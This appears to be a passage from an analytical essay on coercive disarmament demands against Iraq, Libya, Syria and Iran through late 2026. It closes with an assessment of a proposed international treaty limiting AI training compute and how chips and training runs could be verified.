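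Pauly bases much of this account on recordings of Saddam's own meetings, which are unusually good evidence of what a target believed. In one from 1998, Saddam complained that Iraq had met 95% of the demands in three years and might spend another ten years on the rest. He also said that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw". The American aim is only part of the explanation. Inspectors also asked for lists of facilities that could have served as bombing targets, and for access to sites belonging to Saddam's personal security. Another common explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, though Pauly found no new evidence for it. Some Iraqi officials also kept quiet because they feared Saddam.

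Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when he had less reason than ever to expect relief. The threat of invasion seems to have been enough. The inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 km and began destroying them, but could not confirm that Iraq had nothing else. President George W. Bush's last demand was that Saddam leave the country, but he said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left.

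After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme, only some chemical shells from before 1991. They concluded that Saddam had hoped to resume some of the work once sanctions ended. The sanctions and inspections had therefore largely achieved their stated purpose by the time the United States went to war.

### Libya's decision in 2003

On 19 December 2003 Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, explain this by applying three tests to American policy. A policy is proportional if its aims are modest enough for its means. It is reciprocal if both sides understand which concession will earn which reward, and it has coercive credibility if the target believes that refusing will have consequences. In their view, proportionality depends mainly on whether the aim is to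 change a government's policy or to change the government itself.

| Period | Proportional? | Reciprocal? | Credible? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1981–88 | No, because Reagan's underlying aim was to remove Qaddafi | No | Yes | Failure |
| 1989–98 | Yes | No | Yes | Less support for terrorism, but continued weapons programmes |
| 1999–2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disarmament |

American demands on Libya narrowed between the 1980s and 1998. In the 1980s the United States bombed Libya and ran covert operations against Qaddafi. In 1991, after investigators had linked Libyan agents to the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, the United States and Britain demanded the suspects, compensation and an end to support for terrorism. None of these demands required Qaddafi to leave office. In 1998 the two governments accepted a trial in the Netherlands and offered to suspend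 UN sanctions in return for the suspects, while the United States kept its own sanctions over Libya's weapons programmes. This allowed Libya to settle one dispute at a time. It handed over the suspects after the UN secretary-general assured Qaddafi that the trial would not be used to undermine his government.

Jentleson and Whytock think the United States gave up on removing Qaddafi in the early 1990s, but Pauly says it did so only in 1998. Libyan officials told a researcher that after the Lockerbie accusations they had expected an attempt to overthrow them. They had offered to discuss their weapons in 1992 and got a cool reception. If proportionality depends on what the target believes, the second period looks much less proportional than it does in the table.

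The three tests also fit the case partly because Jentleson and Whytock developed their framework alongside it. Conditions inside Libya were changing too. Officials who wanted foreign investment had gained influence over those who wanted to keep defying the West, and Islamist groups were attacking the government. With only three periods to compare, nobody can say how much each change contributed.

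Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the invasion of Iraq with Qaddafi's decision to give up Libya's programmes. Qaddafi announced the decision six days after American soldiers captured Saddam. But Martin Indyk, who led the American side in secret talks in May 1999, says that Libya offered to give up the programmes during those talks. The talks that produced the final agreement began shortly before the invasion. Pauly reports that Saddam's capture nearly made Qaddafi back out, but that a telephone call from Tony Blair, the British prime minister, persuaded him to go ahead.

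The 1999 offer doesn't prove that Qaddafi would have disarmed without the war in Iraq. The Americans set the issue of Libya's weapons aside to concentrate on Lockerbie, so nobody tested the offer. In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya paid A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who ran a black market in nuclear technology, between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges to enrich uranium. A government that had firmly decided to disarm is unlikely to have spent that much, though it might have wanted a fallback in case the talks failed.

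In October 2003, American and British intelligence services seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. They kept the seizure secret and showed Libyan officials the evidence in private. Pauly thinks this discretion succeeded because it removed Libya's reason to fear confessing and suggested that the two governments wanted a deal more than an excuse to attack. The White House also kept the talks secret from Israel and from John Bolton, an American official who favoured a harder line.

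American sanctions gave Qaddafi another reason to settle. Libya's oil industry used American equipment, and the head of its national oil company said in 1999 that engineers were searching junkyards for parts. But higher prices had roughly doubled Libya's oil revenue since 1998, so it was under less financial pressure when it disarmed than it had been a few years earlier. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that military force contributed but was probably not the most important factor. That seems right, although the evidence would also support giving force more weight.

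### What happened to Qaddafi

In 2011 Qaddafi tried to crush an uprising, and NATO intervened under a UN mandate to protect civilians. How to interpret that mandate became a central controversy of the war, according to Chivvis's *Toppling Qaddafi*. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO mainly wanted to overthrow Qaddafi. Rebels killed him in October 2011.

North Korea's government had already said that the 2003 agreement was a way of disarming Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West. Both governments had reasons to pursue their nuclear programmes before 2011, so Libya's example probably strengthened their arguments more than it changed their minds. Qaddafi might also never have managed to build a bomb, since his scientists had struggled with the technology for decades.

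A ruler worried about his survival wants an assurance that covers a rebellion, when he is most likely to need it, but NATO governments could say they had never promised to stand by while Qaddafi attacked his own people. The 2003 assurance came from Bush and Blair, who wanted a particular deal, and both were out of office by 2011, while Libya had given up its nuclear equipment for good.

### Syria from 2013

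On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, and he threatened to bomb Syria. The threat was weak because the British parliament had voted against joining in, Congress seemed likely to refuse its approval, and John Kerry, the secretary of state, said the strikes would be "unbelievably small". Russia, Syria's main ally, then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and President Bashar al-Assad agreed.

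The Syrian case is good evidence for George's advice. Assad could comply and still fight his civil war with conventional weapons, so even a doubtful threat was enough. The agreement also made him useful to the United States, which needed his government to carry it out. Russian pressure may have mattered as much as either of these advantages.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried the last of these out of the country by June 2014, while it was still at war, and specialists destroyed most of the chemicals at sea or in other countries. Air strikes could not have destroyed them safely, even if American commanders had known where they all were.

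But the declaration was incomplete, and Syria amended it many times as inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons asked about gaps. Government forces also began dropping chlorine. Syria could legally keep chlorine for water treatment and industry, but the convention bans its use as a weapon. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the UN and the chemical weapons organisation held Assad's government responsible, but the government denied it. In November Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

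The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase after that attack and joined Britain and France in further strikes in 2018. Neither operation forced Assad to reveal what he had kept. Inspectors got a better chance to look for it only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

### Doubt after disarmament

Even Libya's declaration left out some chemical weapons, which Qaddafi had concealed and the new government reported after his fall. All four governments therefore hid something, and a coercer has good reason to suspect that the next one will too.

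Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of finding a hidden stockpile if one exists. If they search and find nothing, someone who was 50% sure beforehand that there was a stockpile should now be about 17% sure. Someone who was 90% sure should still be about 64% sure. The higher starting estimate might fit Iraq after 1995, when inspectors had already caught the government lying. More searches would help only if they could find things that the earlier ones would have missed.

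South Africa, which had also dismantled its bombs in secret, later gave inspectors its production records and wide access, and they accepted its account. Iraq had burned the equivalent records. South Africa also confessed after the main sanctions had ended, so it had less to fear. A coercer that wants to be sure of disarmament should therefore try to have inspectors present when the weapons are destroyed, and avoid punishing the target for old secrets it reveals.

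Inspectors can't keep a limit in place when the governments behind it lose interest or disagree. Britain and France knew in 1935 that Germany was rearming, and the Security Council had a report blaming Syria in 2017. In both cases, enforcing the limit would have meant risking a war or a quarrel with another power. Iraq's limits lasted because the United States and Britain kept enforcing them, with sanctions that also did great harm to ordinary Iraqis. A target that wants its weapons back only has to wait until one of the governments it fears would rather focus on something else.

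## Demands on Iran's nuclear programme, 2003 to 2026

The United States and its partners have made very different demands of Iran over the same nuclear programme. They first wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium, then settled for limits in 2015. In 2018 the United States again demanded no enrichment and added demands about missiles and Iran's allies. This case comes closer than any other to an experiment on how the size of a demand affects the outcome, though the pressure on Iran and the governments on both sides also changed.

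About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that a reactor or a bomb needs. Centrifuges enrich uranium by removing the other 993. When uranium-235 makes up 3.67% of the total, a level suitable for power reactors, about 184 of those other atoms are left. At 60% about five are left, and at 90%, which is weapons grade, about one. A country that has made reactor fuel has therefore done most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium, and the same machines can do the rest. This is why some governments think any enrichment in Iran is unsafe.

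### No enrichment

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz. In October 2003, seven months after the invasion of Iraq began, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. It called the suspension voluntary and temporary, but the Europeans wanted it made permanent.

In the spring of 2005 Iran offered to enrich uranium only to reactor level and under inspection, starting with about 3,000 centrifuges and expanding later. The Europeans knew that the Bush administration would not accept any enrichment, and turned the offer down. That August they asked Iran for a binding commitment not to make its own nuclear fuel. Iran refused, and by early 2006 it was enriching again.

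The Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, and began imposing sanctions that December. The demand was formally for a pause, but Iran had already agreed to one pause and then been asked to make it permanent. Iran had fewer than 200 centrifuges in place in 2003 and about 19,000 by 2013. The demand hardly changed in those ten years, but complying in 2013 would have meant giving up far more than in 2003.

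### The 2015 deal

In March 2013, at secret talks in Oman, American officials told the Iranians that the United States might accept some enrichment under strict limits. An interim agreement followed in November. In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
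| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Centrifuge workshops | Continuous surveillance | 20 years |
| Uranium from mines and mills | Monitoring | 25 years |

The negotiators chose these numbers to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated this at two or three months before the deal and at least a year under it. Building a working weapon would take longer. Other governments would have had that year to notice a violation and decide how to respond.

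Inspectors watched the declared sites constantly. If they suspected an undeclared one, Iran could dispute their request for at most 24 days before it had to let them in. Critics thought this was long enough to get rid of evidence. That is a fair worry about documents or small equipment, but enriched uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove.

Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges. In January 2016 the United Nations, the EU and the United States lifted their nuclear sanctions, though Washington kept others over terrorism, missiles and human rights. If Iran broke the deal, any of the other participating states could restore the UN sanctions without a veto, a procedure known as "snapback". Iran had no equivalent procedure and could only stop complying if the United States left.

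### Withdrawal and the twelve demands

President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Two weeks later his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands. Iran was to end enrichment, account fully for its past weapons work and let inspectors go anywhere in the country. It was also to stop developing missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, withdraw from Syria, and end its support for Hezbollah in Lebanon, Hamas, the Houthis in Yemen and other armed groups. In return, Pompeo offered to end sanctions and restore full diplomatic relations.

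Iran kept to the deal for another year, then exceeded one limit after another from July 2019. In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

President Biden asked Iran only to return to the 2015 limits, and those talks failed too. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again, which Biden couldn't give. The two sides also disagreed about the American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guard as a terrorist organization and about an investigation into old traces of uranium. By early 2023 an American official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

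### Bombing and the return of UN sanctions

Trump reopened negotiations in April 2025. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran could enrich to 3.67%, and the next day said it must stop enriching. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement because, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), Iran had left serious questions unanswered for more than six years. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of American-Iranian talks. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June.

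Britain, France and Germany then used the snapback procedure, which was due to expire that October under the deal's timetable. *Iran Nuclear Talks Stalled After Sanctions Reimposed* (Davenport, 2025) reports that UN sanctions returned on 28 September. China and Russia dispute that the return was valid, and a VOA editorial setting out the American government's view accuses both of undermining the sanctions. In November, Iran cancelled an agreement on a process for readmitting inspectors to the bombed sites after the IAEA's board passed a resolution pressing it to account for its uranium, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

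### The war of 2026

Talks resumed in February 2026 while American ships and aircraft gathered near Iran. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* relays American press reports on the two positions. The United States wanted Iran to dismantle its three main nuclear sites, hand over its enriched uranium and accept permanent limits. Iran was preparing to offer to suspend most nuclear work for three to five years, then enrich uranium to only 1.5% for medical research. It would also offer to dilute its most enriched uranium in stages under inspection.

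Washington also wanted Iran to scale back its missiles and its support for armed groups, but Iran would not discuss either, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the country's insistence on enrichment came from "a desire for independence and dignity", according to The National's *Araghchi insists Iran's right to nuclear enrichment is non-negotiable* (2026).

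On 26 February the Omani mediator reported significant progress and said technical talks would continue the next week. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the first strikes killed Khamenei. Iran fired on Israel and on Gulf states that host American bases, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The United States blockaded Iranian ports.

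A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum that both presidents signed on 17 June. It required much less of Iran than the United States had wanted in February. According to the text in Axios' *READ* (2026), Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to settle the fate of its enriched uranium, at minimum by diluting it inside Iran. The two sides left enrichment to a further 60 days of talks, and the text does not mention missiles. The United States promised to lift the blockade and let Iran sell oil immediately. A final deal would end all sanctions and include a plan for at least $300 billion of reconstruction. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, adds that Trump suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban.

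The ceasefire broke down about two weeks later. The immediate cause was a dispute over shipping in the strait, not the nuclear programme. The memorandum was vague about who controlled that shipping. *Iran issues list of demands, dampening hopes of reopening Strait of Hormuz* (Torbati, Nikounazar and Boxerman) reports that the United States backed a route along Oman's coast, Iran attacked ships that used it, and the United States restored its blockade.

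Iran has since tried some coercion of its own. In August a senior security official said the Strait of Hormuz would stay shut until the United States lifted its blockade and sanctions, withdrew its forces from around Iran, paid reparations and released frozen assets. The United States has not met this very large demand. Gulf News' *Will Trump meet Iran’s latest price to reopen Strait of Hormuz?* put traffic at just over a dozen ships a day that month, compared with about 130 before the war. By mid-November traffic had risen but was still about 65% below its pre-war level, according to a count that Standart's *Пробив* cites.

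The United States and Iran were still far apart in late November. Profile's *Переговоры США и Ирана зашли в тупик из-за споров об уране* (2026) cites an unnamed source as saying that Washington wants a detailed plan for eliminating the enriched uranium and written guarantees that Iran will not resume enrichment. Iran refuses to send the uranium abroad. It offers to reopen the strait and start nuclear talks a day after the United States meets seven conditions, which include lifting the blockade and oil sanctions and releasing at least $12 billion. Trump said on 20 November that Iran did not want a deal acceptable to him, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026). The two countries' forces had exchanged limited attacks earlier that week. Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz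 reopens* reports that on 26 November Trump raised the possibility of bombing another nuclear site, Pickaxe Mountain.

### Did the narrow demand work?

| Years | Main demand | What Iran did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003–05 | Suspend enrichment, then give it up | Suspended it, then resumed |
| 2006–12 | Suspend enrichment | Expanded it |
| 2013–15 | Accept limits and inspections | Agreed, and complied until 2019 |
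| 2018–20 | Meet the twelve demands | Refused, and later exceeded the 2015 limits |
| 2021–22 | Return to the 2015 limits | Did not agree |
| 2025 to February 2026 | End enrichment | Refused |
| June 2026 | Dilute the uranium and discuss enrichment later | Signed, but fighting soon resumed |

Iran made lasting concessions only when the demand left it some enrichment, as George would have expected. But a narrow demand failed in the talks of 2021–22. It was roughly the one Iran had accepted in 2015, but the United States had since left that deal while Iran was complying with it. This fits Pauly's view that a target will not make concessions in return for a promise it doesn't believe.

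Sanctions are the main rival explanation for the success of 2015. In 2012 the United States and the EU sanctioned Iran's oil trade and banks. Oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, and the currency lost more than half its value. Earlier sanctions had been much milder, so perhaps Iran gave way in 2013 because refusing had become too damaging.

After 2018, American sanctions cut oil exports at least as deeply as before, but Iran met none of the main demands. Severe sanctions may have been necessary in 2013, but after 2018 they weren't enough to win a much larger demand. The comparison is imperfect, because Europe had joined the sanctions of 2012 but opposed those of 2018, and Iran could hope that Trump would lose the next election. Iran's offer of 2005 suggests that it might have accepted limits under light pressure, but nobody tested that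 offer, and Iran wanted to expand the programme later.

The change of government in Tehran also mattered. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after campaigning for relief from sanctions. The United States had already hinted in March that it might accept enrichment, so his election did not cause that concession, but a different president might have made less use of it. Rouhani had also led Iran's negotiators from 2003 to 2005, when he failed to get a deal because the Europeans insisted on no enrichment. As president, he got one once the other side agreed to limit enrichment rather than ban it. Khamenei made the final decision both times. This seems to me the best evidence in the case that the size of the demand mattered, though Rouhani had a stronger reason to settle in 2013 because the sanctions were much harsher.

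The 2015 demand was narrow partly because its limits would expire, so Iran could treat them as a delay. Critics objected that after 15 years Iran could build as large a programme as it liked with international approval, and President Obama conceded that breakout time would by then have shrunk almost to zero. His supporters thought the delay was worth having, and pointed out that Iran would still have to accept inspections and would still have no right to a bomb. The United States left the agreement before the main limits expired, so neither side's prediction was tested. The expiry dates also weakened the assurance to Iran, because Washington was unlikely to welcome an industrial-scale enrichment programme in 2031 and Iran could therefore expect another demand by then.

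Critics in Israel, the Gulf and Congress also complained that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or its allied militias, and gave Iran money to spend on both. The war of 2026 makes this complaint look stronger. VOA lists ten countries that Iran and affiliated groups have struck. But the twelve demands did cover missiles and militias, and Iran gave up neither, so insisting on everything left the United States without the nuclear limits as well.

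The deal's omissions probably weakened its support most in Washington. Because the deal covered only uranium, the United States still had several other disputes with Iran, and a president who cared more about those had a reason to leave even while Iran complied. Demanding concessions on those disputes too might have given the deal more lasting support in Congress, but Iran would probably not have signed it.

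The refusals of 2025 and 2026 are harder to interpret, because Iran had good reason to doubt both that concessions would prevent an attack and that refusal would bring one. Israel and the United States attacked between rounds of talks in 2025, and again in 2026. Yet Trump also called off strikes he had authorised in August, part of a pattern of threats and withdrawals that Xinhua's *U.S., Iran at odds over talks as Hormuz standoff persists* (2026) describes. But Iran had refused to give up enrichment for two decades before anyone bombed it, so weak assurances against attack probably do not fully explain the later refusals.

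### What the bombing achieved

Threats never persuaded Iran to dismantle its enrichment plants. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three plants known to be operating. In October 2026 IAEA head Rafael Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The 2015 deal had left about 5,000 centrifuges running, so in this respect force achieved more than the deal did.

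The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks of June 2025 began, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), which carries a Reuters dispatch from the day before the 2026 war, reports that the agency and Western governments believed most of it had survived. Iran had stored much of it in tunnels at Isfahan that apparently escaped destruction. Enriching it from 60% to weapons grade would take only about 1% of the work of enriching natural uranium to that level, so a small hidden plant would be enough. Shortly before the first attack, Iran had also announced a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors have never seen it, and in February 2026 they did not know exactly where it was.

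Until June 2025 inspectors could measure the stockpile, which they should do every month under IAEA guidelines. They have had no access to the bombed sites since. In the three months before the board's November 2026 meeting, they inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power station, which runs on Russian fuel. The agency says it can't rule out that Iran has diverted material to other uses, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

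The bombing caused only part of this loss. Iran had already ended the wider inspections in 2021 and removed cameras in 2022, as it reduced its compliance with the deal the United States had left. But until the bombing, the agency still knew how much enriched uranium was at the declared sites.

Iran's government says that routine inspections are "materially impracticable" under attack, as the state outlet Press TV puts it in *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). It will not let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war has ended permanently and the United States has met Iran's conditions. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to a visit. They may be right, but Iran has a military reason to refuse. An inspector who found the uranium would also show the United States and Israel what to bomb next. Coe and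 Vaynman think this kind of danger makes arms control rare. Iran may also find the uncertainty about the uranium useful in bargaining.

Satellites and spies can fill only part of the gap. Even an analyst at FDD, an American think tank that favours strong pressure on Iran, called them "nowhere near sufficient" (FDD, 2025). In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with China and Russia opposed. FDD does not expect the Council to impose new penalties (*IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026).

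While the 2015 deal held, the United States could say with some confidence that Iran was about a year from having the material for a bomb. An estimate now depends on whether Iran can reach the uranium and whether it has a working plant that nobody else has found. The United States cannot learn either by bombing. Inspectors could find out, but Iran would have to admit them, and it says it won't while the United States is threatening to attack again.

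## What a compute limit demands and how it could be checked

Iran's centrifuges could make either reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so inspectors had to check how the centrifuges were being used as well as count them. AI chips pose a similar problem on a larger scale, because the same chips can train a new system or run an existing one for millions of customers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has published an unusually detailed plan for limiting large-scale computation. Its staff think that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty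 that the United States and China would lead and other states would join. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last until superintelligence would be safe to build, possibly for decades, and they admit that neither government is worried enough to sign it now.

### What a state would give up

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer was using only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover further training of existing models, because developers have published many of them and nobody can recall the copies.

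Companies already train models above these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict a system's capabilities before training it. Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that specify a ban, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. A government that hears only that a rival wants "a compute limit" therefore learns very little about what it would lose.

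The rules on chips would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters, register them and bring them into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

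The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, let developers spread training over many small sites, or produce more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number, but the main hardware companies employ about a million people.

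| Demand | What the state gives up | Closest match in George's terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not begin a run above the limit | More capable systems, and any lead they would bring | Deterrence |
| Halt a run already under way | The same, plus the time and money already spent | Type A (stop) |
| End restricted research | New methods, and some researchers' careers | Type A (stop) |
| Move or surrender installed chips | Control of equipment it already owns | Type B (undo) |
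| Register chips and admit inspectors | Secrecy about commercial and military computing | None of these |

George's types are a poor guide to whether a target will comply, but they show how much depends on timing. A state that has not started a forbidden run can comply by doing nothing, without visibly backing down, whereas a government with a run under way has to order it stopped and be seen to do so. The same treaty provision can therefore be a deterrent threat to one state and a type A demand to another.

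Deterrence alone might be enough to enforce a ban on future training, but a verified ban also requires compellence, as the last row shows. Even a government with no wish to train a large model would have to declare its chips and let foreigners examine them for as long as the limit lasted.

### Whether one number makes the demand narrow

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is exact, but a state deciding whether the demand is narrow also has to consider everything needed to check compliance.

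The draft would still let states run existing AI systems, which is how most people use AI, and ask for exemptions to train systems for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. A country that mainly wants cheap access to today's AI might find that acceptable.

The chips that inspectors need to watch also serve banks, hospitals, laboratories and armies. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, operators would have to switch off any group of chips if inspectors could not tell what it was doing. Military and intelligence data centres would get lighter inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that other states might think this unfair, and that the plan would give up the American lead in AI and risk leaking sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe put technologies this widely used, with military and civilian versions this similar, in the worst category for arms control.

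The draft also treats its members unequally. At first, only the United States and China would sit on its governing council, and each could veto a change to the thresholds, while other members could not. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately for 30 days if he thought delay dangerous. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, cooperate while the others made sure it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

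Under most arms-control treaties, a state that leaves can start building again. A state that left this treaty would have less than it had when it joined, much as Czechoslovakia was less able to resist after giving up its border forts. The treaty could therefore be an agreed limit for the two countries with a veto but feel imposed to all the others.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide the job of checking such a treaty into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure chips at declared sites are not used for anything forbidden.

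New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories. China's growing domestic industry makes this harder, but a chip factory is very difficult to hide.

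Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only very large ones, accounts for 15% of the chips.

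Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. A centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look unusual on a building of its size. A centre with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller found on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres, because these use no more power than many other businesses.

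Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold or facility size at which a method of enforcement stops working. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first, at around 10,000 H100s. Inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They find no comparable breaking point for chips that inspectors have tracked from the factory or can already see.

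This is a serious problem for a limit as low as MIRI's. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 100 would need about four months and 1,000 about 12 days. A hidden site that satellites would probably miss could therefore finish a forbidden run before its government's next 90-day chip report was due.

A ban that began at 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to enforce, since 1,000 chips would take 32 years to reach it and 10,000 would take more than three. It would also allow a thousand times as much training compute as a ban that began at 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI considers lower limits safer, but satellites can do less to enforce them.

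Even the 16-chip rule leaves a gap, because an unregistered cluster of exactly 16 chips could, in about ten weeks, reach the lower limit, which applies to further training of an existing model.

The draft therefore relies heavily on sales records, on spies, and on whistleblowers, who would receive asylum. States could also ask for inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. The whole council would have to agree to each inspection, so as the text stands the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Doing so would arouse suspicion, but it would also keep inspectors from seeing the chips.

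The figure of 10,000 chips is uncertain because it comes from a single study of public images, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better, and an informer could reveal a site of any size. But their analysis covers only technical obstacles and leaves out the graphics chips in home computers. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not consider how two rivals would check each other's police work, which may be harder than finding a building.

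### Watching what known chips do

At a declared site, inspectors would use cameras and measure electricity consumption and network traffic. The operator would declare what each group of chips had been doing, and inspectors could repeat some of the work to see whether they got the same results. They could also restrict the site to slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so slow cables would largely prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

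Chips could eventually report on their own use, which would reduce the number of foreign inspectors needed on site. Scher and colleagues think that reporting secure enough to trust is two to five years away. Until then, the treaty would have to rely on inspectors.

If everything else failed, the operator could cut the power and inspectors could confirm that the chips were off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this last resort when they conclude that declared chips are manageable, and they are probably right about the engineering. But a state that had agreed only to limit its training would lose all use of the chips, so the coercer would gain certainty by demanding much more.

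Some violations would leave very little to inspect. A few researchers could develop a new kind of AI on ordinary computers, or someone could keep a copy of a model that a government had promised to delete. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The largest published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers save many copies during training, and no known method can prove that a state has destroyed every copy.

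American aircraft could photograph Soviet missiles leaving Cuba, but no comparable observation could confirm that a developer had deleted a model. A demand to halt training also becomes less useful as the run nears its end, because the developer already has a nearly finished copy to hide. If a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training, and would have to cover much smaller clusters. Barnett therefore argues that restraint has to come before anyone trains such a model.

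### Why the demand grows

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. In a little over four years at that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²², and 16 unregistered chips could train it in a week instead of two years. Barnett reports estimates of annual improvement from threefold to sixtyfold. At the top of that range, the same hundredfold drop would take less than 14 months.

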